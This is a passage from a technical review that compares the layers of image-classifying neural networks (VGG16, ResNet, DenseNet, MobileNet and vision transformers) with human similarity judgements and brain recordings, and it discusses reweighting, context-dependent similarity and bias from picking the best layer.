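Agreement at the two levels can also have different consequences. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily people can understand the features of six vision transformers, two trained on labels and four trained on text or on pictures alone. Participants saw examples of what a feature responds to, then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new picture or described the feature in words.

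Models with more understandable features also matched people better on coarse similarity. The correlation between the clicking scores and agreement with people was 0.84 for THINGS and 0.71 for the coarse Levels triplets. For fine similarity, it was 0.20 on Levels and −0.41 on NIGHTS, a set of visual similarity judgements. With only six models, these figures are rough, and only the THINGS correlation was statistically significant. Still, they suggest that agreement at one level is poor evidence of agreement at the other. Colin and colleagues also found that agreement was generally lower for coarse similarity, which is where Muttenthaler and colleagues saw the most room for improvement.

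The label-trained ViT-B in this study had the highest clicking score. The correlation could not be as high as 0.84 unless that network also matched THINGS better than the six-model average. By contrast, the ViT-B that Muttenthaler and colleagues trained scored 34.9% on THINGS, close to chance. Differences in training or measurement could explain this, so neither result is necessarily typical of vision transformers.

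Line drawings allow researchers to separate category from appearance. *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks* (Mukherjee and Rogers, 2025) compared five networks with people's judgements of two kinds of drawing. For sketches of recognisable objects, category information dominated the judgements, and the networks' features added little to it. This agrees with Jozwik and colleagues' finding that written category labels predicted people's arrangements better than any layer. For drawings of novel objects, which have no familiar category, the networks' features explained a significant part of the judgements that nothing else accounted for. A transformer trained on pictures and descriptions matched people best on both kinds of drawing.

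Novel drawings would be a useful test of the last two layers of a classifier. For a recognisable object, a layer can score well by reflecting the object's category. For a shape that belongs to none of the 1,000 classes, no logit corresponds to a correct answer, and people have to rely on appearance. Mukherjee and Rogers compared whole networks, so their results don't show which of the two layers better matches human judgements of such shapes.

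### One domain or many

These results suggest why some studies favour the penultimate layer and others favour the logits. If all the pictures come from one domain, such as furniture, people have to compare details, many of which the logits drop, so hidden layers would match human judgements better. If the pictures come from many domains, people mostly compare categories, which the logits emphasise, so the logits would match better.

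The two AlexNet studies seem to fit this explanation. Peterson and colleagues used mostly single-domain image sets and found the best match in the penultimate layer, while Jozwik and colleagues used many kinds of object and found it in the class scores. However, the penultimate layer was also best for Peterson and colleagues' mixed set, "various". This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because Peterson and colleagues tested softmax probabilities and predicted labels instead of logits.

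The THINGS results are a bigger problem for the idea that the range of the pictures determines which layer fits best. The THINGS objects are extremely varied, so the logits should match human judgements better than the penultimate layer. Without reweighting, they do in ordinary softmax networks. After reweighting, though, the penultimate layer nearly always matches better, and with other training objectives it often does even without reweighting. All these comparisons use the same pictures, so the range of the pictures cannot explain why the better layer changes.

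Another problem with the explanation is that a domain such as animals is not a single class. Animals fill hundreds of ImageNet's classes, so many of the logits help to tell a leopard from a cheetah. The training labels encourage the network to preserve differences between classes, but not differences within a class, such as those between two photographs of teapots. Even within a class, the logits can predict human judgements well. In Lake and colleagues' typicality experiment, the score for the correct class predicted people's ratings about as well as the best hidden layer did. Judging how typical a teapot looks is not the same as comparing two teapots, but both depend on differences within the class.

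There is some evidence that the range of pictures matters for the penultimate layer itself. Muttenthaler and colleagues computed rank correlations between Peterson and colleagues' ratings and the raw features of three vision transformers trained on ImageNet labels:

| Network | Mixed set | Average of the five single-domain sets |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| ViT-B | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| ViT-L | 0.12 | 0.22 |

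All three did worse when the pictures came from many domains, as the explanation predicts for a hidden layer. But VGG's raw penultimate features did about as well on the mixed set as on the other five, explaining 37% of the variance in the mixed set and 36% on average in the others. Penultimate layers therefore do not always do worse across domains, and whether they do may depend on how strongly training has pushed the classes apart.

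The range of pictures probably affects the size of the gap between the two layers, but it matters less than whether researchers fit weights and how they trained the network. The Levels triplets would allow a much better test, because they all come from the same collection of photographs. If the explanation is right, the logits should match human judgements better than the penultimate layer does on coarse triplets, and worse on fine ones.

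### When the context changes

All the comparisons above depend on each pair of pictures having one correct similarity. If people's sense of similarity shifts with context, a fixed measure can't fully match their judgements at any layer, however well researchers choose its weights.

Suppose people compare a horse pulling a cart, a dog and a canoe. Describe each picture with two features, "animal" and "vehicle", so that the horse and cart are (1, 1), the dog is (1, 0) and the canoe is (0, 1). If the features have weights *a* and *v*, the weighted inner products are:

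- horse and cart with dog: *a*
- horse and cart with canoe: *v*
- dog with canoe: 0

If *a* is larger than *v*, the canoe is the odd one out, and if *v* is larger, the dog is. Suppose people choose the canoe after seeing a deer and the dog after seeing a lorry. A fixed pair of weights gives the same answer in both contexts, so if half the participants see each context, it can match at most half of the answers.

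Context causes this problem only when people give different answers for the same three pictures. In Zheng and colleagues' example, people may pair milk with tomato when the third picture is a table, but with wine when wine replaces the table. A fixed measure can produce both answers if milk is more similar to wine than to tomato.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built a similarity measure that changes with the context. They first apply a linear transformation to a network's features and scale the result to length 1. The similarity of pictures *i* and *j* in the context of picture *c* is then

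*s*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢᵀ*A*(*c*)*x*ⱼ,

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the transformed features. *A*(*c*) has the same role as the weighting *W*ᵀ*W* in a classifier's final layer, or *M*ᵀ*M* in a reweighted comparison, but a small network computes a new one for each context picture. It uses at most 32 directions of the 768-dimensional feature space, so each context selects a limited set of properties to compare.

The human data came from an earlier experiment by Roads and Love. Participants saw an ImageNet picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each answer into six triplets, each with the two chosen pictures and one of the six rejected ones. They treated the central picture as the context and the rejected one as the odd one out. They fitted the measure to about a million triplets and tested it on about 126,000 others:

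| Features | Raw | Fitted without context | Fitted with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT after AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |

Context added 7 to 10 points for every set of features. The gain was about as large after AligNet, so making a fixed arrangement of pictures more human-like was not a substitute for context. In one of the paper's examples, the three pictures are the horse and cart, the dog, and the canoe, and the context is a deer. Without context, the measure picked the dog as the odd one out, but with context it picked the canoe, as the participant had.

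However, the task makes context unusually helpful. Participants chose the two pictures most similar to the central one, so the odd one out is always the picture they found least similar to it. A fixed measure could use the same information by picking whichever of the three pictures is least like the central one. The measures without context were never given the central picture, so part of the gain may come from having that picture at all, rather than from changing the weights. Born and colleagues point out a related weakness, which is that the triplets treat the two chosen pictures as more similar to each other than to the rejected one, although participants were never asked to judge this.

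The results show that the context picture helps predict people's choices, but they don't show how much of the improvement requires a flexible measure. Researchers could test this by comparing the new measure with a fixed one that also receives the central picture. They could also ask people directly which of the same three pictures is the odd one out in different contexts. The share of triplets whose most common answer changes would show how much any fixed measure must miss, whichever layer supplies the features.

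## Comparing layers across VGG16, DenseNet, ResNet, MobileNet and vision transformers

Much of the layer-by-layer evidence on human similarity judgements comes from AlexNet and VGG16, in which each layer passes its output only to the next. Many newer networks connect their layers in other ways and differ in what comes just before the class scores. Their penultimate layer can therefore be of a different kind from VGG16's, which makes it harder to match layers between networks.

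### What comes just before the class scores

| Network | Penultimate layer | Values per picture |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Trained fully connected layer | 4,096 |
| ResNet-50 | Average over positions | 2,048 |
| DenseNet-169 | Average over positions | 1,664 |
| MobileNet | Average over positions | 1,024 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Class token, or sometimes an average over patches | 768 |

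VGG16's penultimate layer has about 16.8 million weights, and the fully connected layer before it has over 100 million. The earlier layer has separate weights for every position in the picture, so it can treat ears near the top differently from ears near the bottom.

ResNet-50, DenseNet-169 and MobileNet have no hidden fully connected layers. Their last convolutional layer produces a grid of 7 by 7 positions, and the network averages each filter's 49 values. This step, called global average pooling, has no weights. If *h*ₚ is the list of filter values at position *p*, the logits are

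*z* = *W*(*h*₁ + … + *h*₄₉)/49 + *b*,

which equals the average of *Wh*ₚ + *b* over all positions. In effect, the network scores the classes at each position and then averages the scores. The penultimate layer adds nothing learned to the last convolutional layer. It only discards the positions.

That can change the similarities a great deal. Suppose a layer has two positions and two filters, one for dogs and one for balls. A photograph with a dog on the left and a ball on the right gives (4, 0) at the left position and (0, 4) at the right, and its mirror image gives the reverse. Averaging over the positions gives (2, 2) for both photographs, so their cosine is 1. Keeping the positions gives (4, 0, 0, 4) and (0, 4, 4, 0), so their cosine is 0. Mehta and Bonner kept the positions, so their last candidate layer in ResNet-50, the final block before the averaging, has about 100,000 values per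 picture. Most other groups use the 2,048 averages.

Transformers offer even more choices of representation. ViT-B/16 cuts a photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch as a token, a list of 768 numbers. It adds a class token that doesn't correspond to any patch. Twelve blocks then update each of the 197 tokens using information from the others. In the standard design, the final layer computes the class scores from the class token alone, so that token's final values are the penultimate layer.

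Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, used the class token for most of their transformers but the average of the patch tokens for one. Mehta and Bonner used all 197 tokens as a single list of about 151,000 numbers. Two studies of "the last layer of ViT-B/16" could therefore be testing mostly different numbers. The choice matters because, when a network scores classes from the class token, the patch tokens leaving its last block do not affect the scores, so training on labels does not directly shape them.

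### Depth in networks with shortcuts

ResNets contain skip connections, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to the result:

*y* = *x* + *F*(*x*).

If the input is (4, 2, 0) and the block computes (0, 1, 3), the output is their sum, (4, 3, 3). Part of every block's output is therefore its input. Information can also reach the end by routes of different lengths. In ResNet-50, the longest passes through 50 layers with weights and the shortest through six.

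A DenseNet concatenates features instead of summing them, so each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The last block of DenseNet-169 starts with 640 values per position, and each of its 32 layers appends 32 more, for a total of 640 + 32 × 32 = 1,664. The penultimate layer therefore combines features from 33 different depths, and more than a third of these features come from before the last block.

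MobileNet's layers can be counted in two ways because it splits an ordinary convolution into two steps that take less computation. The first filters each channel separately, and the second mixes the channels. In Debian's copy of the Keras code for MobileNet, *mobilenet.py*, 13 such pairs follow the first convolution, so one can count them as 13 layers or 26.

The meaning of a statement such as "agreement peaks at 70% of the depth" depends on whether depth is counted in recorded layers or in processing steps. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine architectures and recorded the output of each block after its branches merged. This gave them 8 layers for AlexNet, 16 for VGG16, 20 for ResNet-50 and 103 for DenseNet-201. They plotted the results by the number of processing steps, which ranged from 25 in AlexNet to 825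 in the most complicated network.

### Colour choices for emotional pictures

Gupta and Gupta (2020), in *Investigating Emotion-Color Association in Deep Neural Networks*, tested VGG16, DenseNet169, ResNet50 and MobileNet on the colours people associate with emotional pictures. They showed 56 students 50 greyscale pictures, ten each for anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. The students chose red, green, black, yellow or blue for each picture, according to how it made them feel.

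To get predictions from a network, Gupta and Gupta computed its features for every picture and for an image of each colour. They took the cosine between the picture's features and those of each colour, then divided each of the five cosines by their sum. They correlated the results with the shares of participants who chose each colour, across all 250 combinations of picture and colour. For the fitted version, they first linearly transformed the features into 75 new ones and set negative values to zero.

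| Network | Layer in the code | Features | Raw correlation | Fitted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | fc2 | 4,096 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| DenseNet169 | avg_pool | 1,664 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| ResNet50 | avg_pool | 2,048 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| MobileNet | reshape_2 | 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

Gupta and Gupta say that they mostly used the last layer before the classification layer, but the MobileNet row almost certainly contains logits. In Debian's copy of the code, the network averages over positions, which gives 1,024 values, and then applies a convolution that produces one score per class. The "reshape_2" layer only rearranges those 1,000 scores into a list before the softmax. Gupta and Gupta used TensorFlow, which has its own version of this code, but their layer has the same name and the same number of values. The table therefore compares three penultimate layers with one set of logits, so MobileNet's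 last place is weak evidence about its architecture.

The fitted correlations also fall in step with the number of features, from 4,096 down to 1,000. The transformation has 75 weights per feature, or about 307,000 for VGG16 and 75,000 for MobileNet, all estimated from 200 combinations at a time. With only four networks this order could be a coincidence, but a layer with more features gives the fit more weights to adjust, whatever the architecture. The raw correlations are too close to rank. Even if all 250 combinations were independent, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.06, and the real uncertainty is larger because there were only 50 pictures.

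The fitted scores are probably too high as well. Gupta and Gupta held out combinations of picture and colour rather than whole pictures. When they tested a picture's match with red, for example, the fit had usually used about three of that picture's four other colours. Because the five shares add up to one, those three greatly limit what the share for red can be. Holding out whole pictures lowered the fitted scores for Peterson and colleagues' ratings, and would probably do so here too.

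The raw correlation of 0.33 may also have little to do with emotion. For 40% of the pictures, the colour closest to the picture in VGG16's penultimate layer was also the participants' most popular choice. It matched the colour assigned to the picture's intended emotion for only 24%, when giving the same answer every time would score 20%. A network would produce this pattern if it placed nearly all greyscale pictures closest to one colour, such as black, and participants also chose that colour often. Gupta and Gupta checked their result by swapping the colour labels, which reduced the correlation to between −0.09 and 0.11. But swapping the labels also moves the popular colour, so the check cannot rule out this explanation. After fitting, agreement with the participants' most popular choice rose to 56% and agreement with the intended emotion's colour rose to 40%, which is better evidence of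 a link between particular pictures and colours.

The experiment compared several layers only in VGG16. Agreement with human judgements rose from the early pooling layers to the penultimate layer, as in the similarity studies, but the experiment did not test VGG16's logits. It therefore shows that agreement rises with depth for a new kind of judgement in one architecture, but not whether the penultimate layer or the logits agree better with human judgements in any of the four architectures.

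### The same architectures on similarity judgements

*Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020) describes a larger experiment, which also supplied Born and colleagues' data. People picked the two pictures most similar to a central one, giving 384,277 answers from 5,572 people. The experiment used the penultimate layer of MobileNet as well as those of the other networks. Each answer implies 13 comparisons, such as "the centre picture is closer to this picture than to that one", and guessing gets half of them right.

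The table sets their raw results beside the reweighted THINGS results of Muttenthaler and colleagues, where guessing gets a third right.

| Network | Roads and Love: cosine | Roads and Love: Euclidean distance | Muttenthaler and colleagues: reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 69.0% | 56.05% |
| VGG16 | 74.4% | 63.1% | 55.86% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 55.18% |
| MobileNet | 72.8% | 69.5% | 54.98% |
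| InceptionV3 | 65.5% | 64.7% | 55.84% |

With the cosine, the first four networks lie within 2.4 points of one another. With Euclidean distance, VGG16 drops by 11 points, from second place to last, so using only this measure could suggest that VGG16 is the least human-like design in the table. Euclidean distance also depends on how strongly a picture activates the layer, which seems to matter more in VGG16's fully connected layer than in the averaged layers.

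InceptionV3 scored only 65.5%, but it may not be a real exception. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested a different trained copy, which matched people as well as ResNet-50 did. Label smoothing is a likely cause of the low score, since InceptionV3's designers introduced the technique with that network. Reweighting may also have helped the second copy.

Muttenthaler and colleagues could test the effect of architecture better than most, because 16 of their networks came from one earlier study that trained them all with the same objective. These included DenseNets, ResNets, MobileNets and several Inception networks. Their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.7% to 80.8%, but their agreement with people after reweighting ranged only from 54.97% to 56.05%. This 1.08-point range is about 3% of the distance between guessing and the noise ceiling. By contrast, two versions of ResNet-152 trained with different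 recipes were 5.3 points apart.

Raw agreement also varied little. A wide version of MobileNet-V2 reached 50.67%, within two points of ResNet-50 and VGG16. The number of weights made no visible difference, and Muttenthaler and colleagues found the same pattern in both experiments in which people arranged pictures on a screen. MobileNet comes last among the four main architectures in both studies with the cosine or after reweighting, so it may have a slight disadvantage, but VGG16 scores less than two points higher with more than 30 times as many weights.

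The EfficientNets, another family of convolutional networks, seem to contradict this. Their reweighted scores ranged from 49.3% to 52.4%, well below those of the other families. They also came from a different source, with its own training recipe. ALIGN, a model trained on pictures paired with text, uses an EfficientNet to process its pictures and reached 60.81%, so the design can support much better agreement than the ImageNet versions show.

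Muttenthaler and colleagues also measured raw agreement at different depths in several architectures, and it was generally higher in later layers. The rise with depth is therefore not limited to AlexNet and VGG16.

### Vision transformers

Transformers trained on ImageNet alone did far worse. The five for which Muttenthaler and colleagues list raw scores matched between 37.0% and 42.0% of human choices, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Each figure is the better score from the model's last two layers, so neither layer did well. Poor classification doesn't explain these results, since one ViT-B/16 classified 77.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, slightly more than ResNet-50, but matched only 38.3% of human choices.

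At least four of these five transformers had a different objective from the convolutional networks. Softmax makes the classes compete. The transformers used a sigmoid loss, which asks a separate yes-or-no question for each class:

*p*ₖ = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*ₖ)).

A network trained with softmax can give a husky photograph a fairly high logit for "wolf" as long as the logit for "husky" is much higher. Training with the sigmoid loss pushes the "wolf" logit down until the probability of "wolf" is low, regardless of the "husky" logit. This could weaken the similarity between related classes, so the training objective is a serious confound.

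It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. A ResNet-50 trained with the sigmoid loss reached 55.34% after reweighting, compared with 55.97% for the version trained with softmax. The transformers trained on ImageNet reached only about 48% to 51%. And other transformers with the same loss did much better when they had more pictures to learn from:

| Transformer | Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Raw agreement | Reweighted agreement |
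|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/32 | ImageNet | 72.18% | 40.28% | 48.31% |
| ViT-S/32 | ImageNet-21K | 72.93% | 46.16% | 56.60% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 77.66% | 38.31% | 50.48% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 83.77% | 44.62% | 56.49% |
| ViT-G/14 | JFT-3B | 89.01% | 53.94% | 61.18% |

ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and JFT-3B is a private Google collection of about three billion images in about 30,000 classes. Training on ImageNet-21K raised the small and the medium transformer's agreement with human judgements after reweighting by six to eight points, although the accuracy of ViT-S/32 hardly changed. ViT-G/14 had higher raw agreement than VGG16 or ResNet-50.

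CLIP offers the fairest comparison of the two designs because its developers trained ResNet and transformer versions on the same images and text. After reweighting, the five ResNets matched people on 59.9% to 61.1% of triplets and the three transformers on 60.5% to 60.7%, so the choice of design hardly mattered given enough data and the same kind of training. These figures are for CLIP's final output, which it compares with text, so they do not show whether the two designs agree with people at corresponding hidden layers.

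The low scores of ImageNet transformers therefore seem to come from the combination of their design, a fairly small training set and a particular training recipe. A transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about pictures than a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, so it has more to learn from its data. That may be why the extra pictures helped so much. None of these experiments separated the causes by training a ResNet and a transformer on ImageNet with identical settings and comparing the last two layers of each with human judgements.

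Mehta and Bonner trained both designs from scratch, but with a different training recipe for each, and they compared sets of labels within each design, not the designs with each other. They tested ViT-B/16 after 20 of its 90 scheduled passes through the training images, choosing among the outputs of all 12 blocks. A fully trained transformer might have a different best layer.

Mao and colleagues compared every layer of a transformer, CLIP's ViT-B/16, with brain activity. At each layer, they trained a small network to redescribe the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They matched these features with the responses of small volumes of brain tissue in eight people viewing natural photographs. The early layers already seemed to build abstract information out of simple visual features. Later layers carried both kinds of information, with a growing emphasis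 on meaning. If label-trained transformers behave similarly, the familiar order from edges to parts to categories may describe them less well than it describes AlexNet. This is only a hint, because CLIP learned from text and brain responses are not similarity judgements.

### Different paths to a similar fit

If two architectures transform pictures differently, a layer in one may have no counterpart in the other. Storrs, Mehrer and colleagues found signs of this in a short conference paper, *Architecture matters*. They compared four networks with brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 pictures, focusing on the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. They also mapped the layers so that those with similar tables of dissimilarities lay close together.

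AlexNet and VGG16 followed similar paths across the map from their first layer to their last. ResNet-50's path was different and much less smooth. In raw comparisons with the brain data, GoogLeNet matched best, while ResNet-50 matched relatively poorly even though it was the best classifier of the four networks.

Storrs and colleagues (2021) reached almost the opposite conclusion with nine architectures, including the original four, and what appear to be the same scans. The main difference was that they fitted the networks to the brain data. They reduced each layer to the 100 directions along which 3,020 other photographs varied most, and fitted a weight to each direction. They then fitted another weight to each layer to combine the layers into one prediction, which they tested on pictures and people not used for fitting.

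Before the directions were reweighted, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than individual people typically differ from one another, but none did afterwards. On average, the variance explained rose from about 20% to 48% of what any model could explain. Neither the depth of a network nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted how well it did.

Both conclusions can be right, because the architectures arrange pictures differently but all contain most of the information that predicts the brain data, and fitting recovers it. In Avitan and Golan's simulations, flexible fitting also made networks more alike, so equal scores after fitting are weak evidence that the architectures work in the same way. With only 62 pictures and noisy scans, small differences would also be hard to detect.

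The layers that best match data from the inferior temporal cortex lie earlier than those that best predict people's similarity judgements. Without reweighting, agreement with the brain data peaked between about half and three quarters of the way through the networks, and in most of them it fell sharply towards the output. Storrs and colleagues suggest that training for a single correct label discourages late layers from representing degrees of similarity. Reweighting each layer moved the average peak from 56% of the depth to 70%, again favouring later layers.

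### Picking the best of many layers

Researchers often test every layer of a network and report the highest score. That score is usually a little too high, because the top layer's lead is partly due to chance in which pictures were tested, and testing more layers makes a high score by chance more likely.

Suppose every layer of every network has a true correlation of 0.30 with human judgements, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of AlexNet's 8 layers would then score about 0.34 on average. The best of the 103 layers that Storrs and colleagues recorded in DenseNet-201 would score about 0.38, so DenseNet would look better only because more of its layers were measured. In practice the bias is smaller, because neighbouring layers are similar and their errors tend to go in the same direction. Using more pictures and people reduces it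 further.

This problem is much smaller when only the last two layers are compared. In the same example, the better of two layers would score about 0.32. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose the better of the penultimate layer and the logits using the same triplets on which they reported scores, but with over a million answers the effect on their scores should be tiny. A bigger drawback of choosing the better layer for each network is that a table of the resulting scores can compare one network's logits with another network's penultimate layer.

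The same bias can enter through other choices. Gupta and Gupta tried transformations with up to 175 output features and chose 75 because the correlation was highest there. They don't mention setting any pictures aside for this choice or say which network they used to make it. If they used VGG16, that would have given it a slight advantage over the other three.

Choosing a layer in advance, as Roads and Love did, avoids this bias, but it understates how well a network matches human judgements if a different layer matches them better. Storrs and colleagues instead combined all the layers in their main comparison, so their result describes the network as a whole rather than any one layer.

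Mehta and Bonner chose the layer on one set of pictures and scored it on another, which avoids the bias without fixing the layer in advance. But their confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty in that choice, because they kept the chosen layer fixed when calculating them. Repeating the whole procedure with different divisions of the pictures would show how often the penultimate layer scores highest, and by how much.
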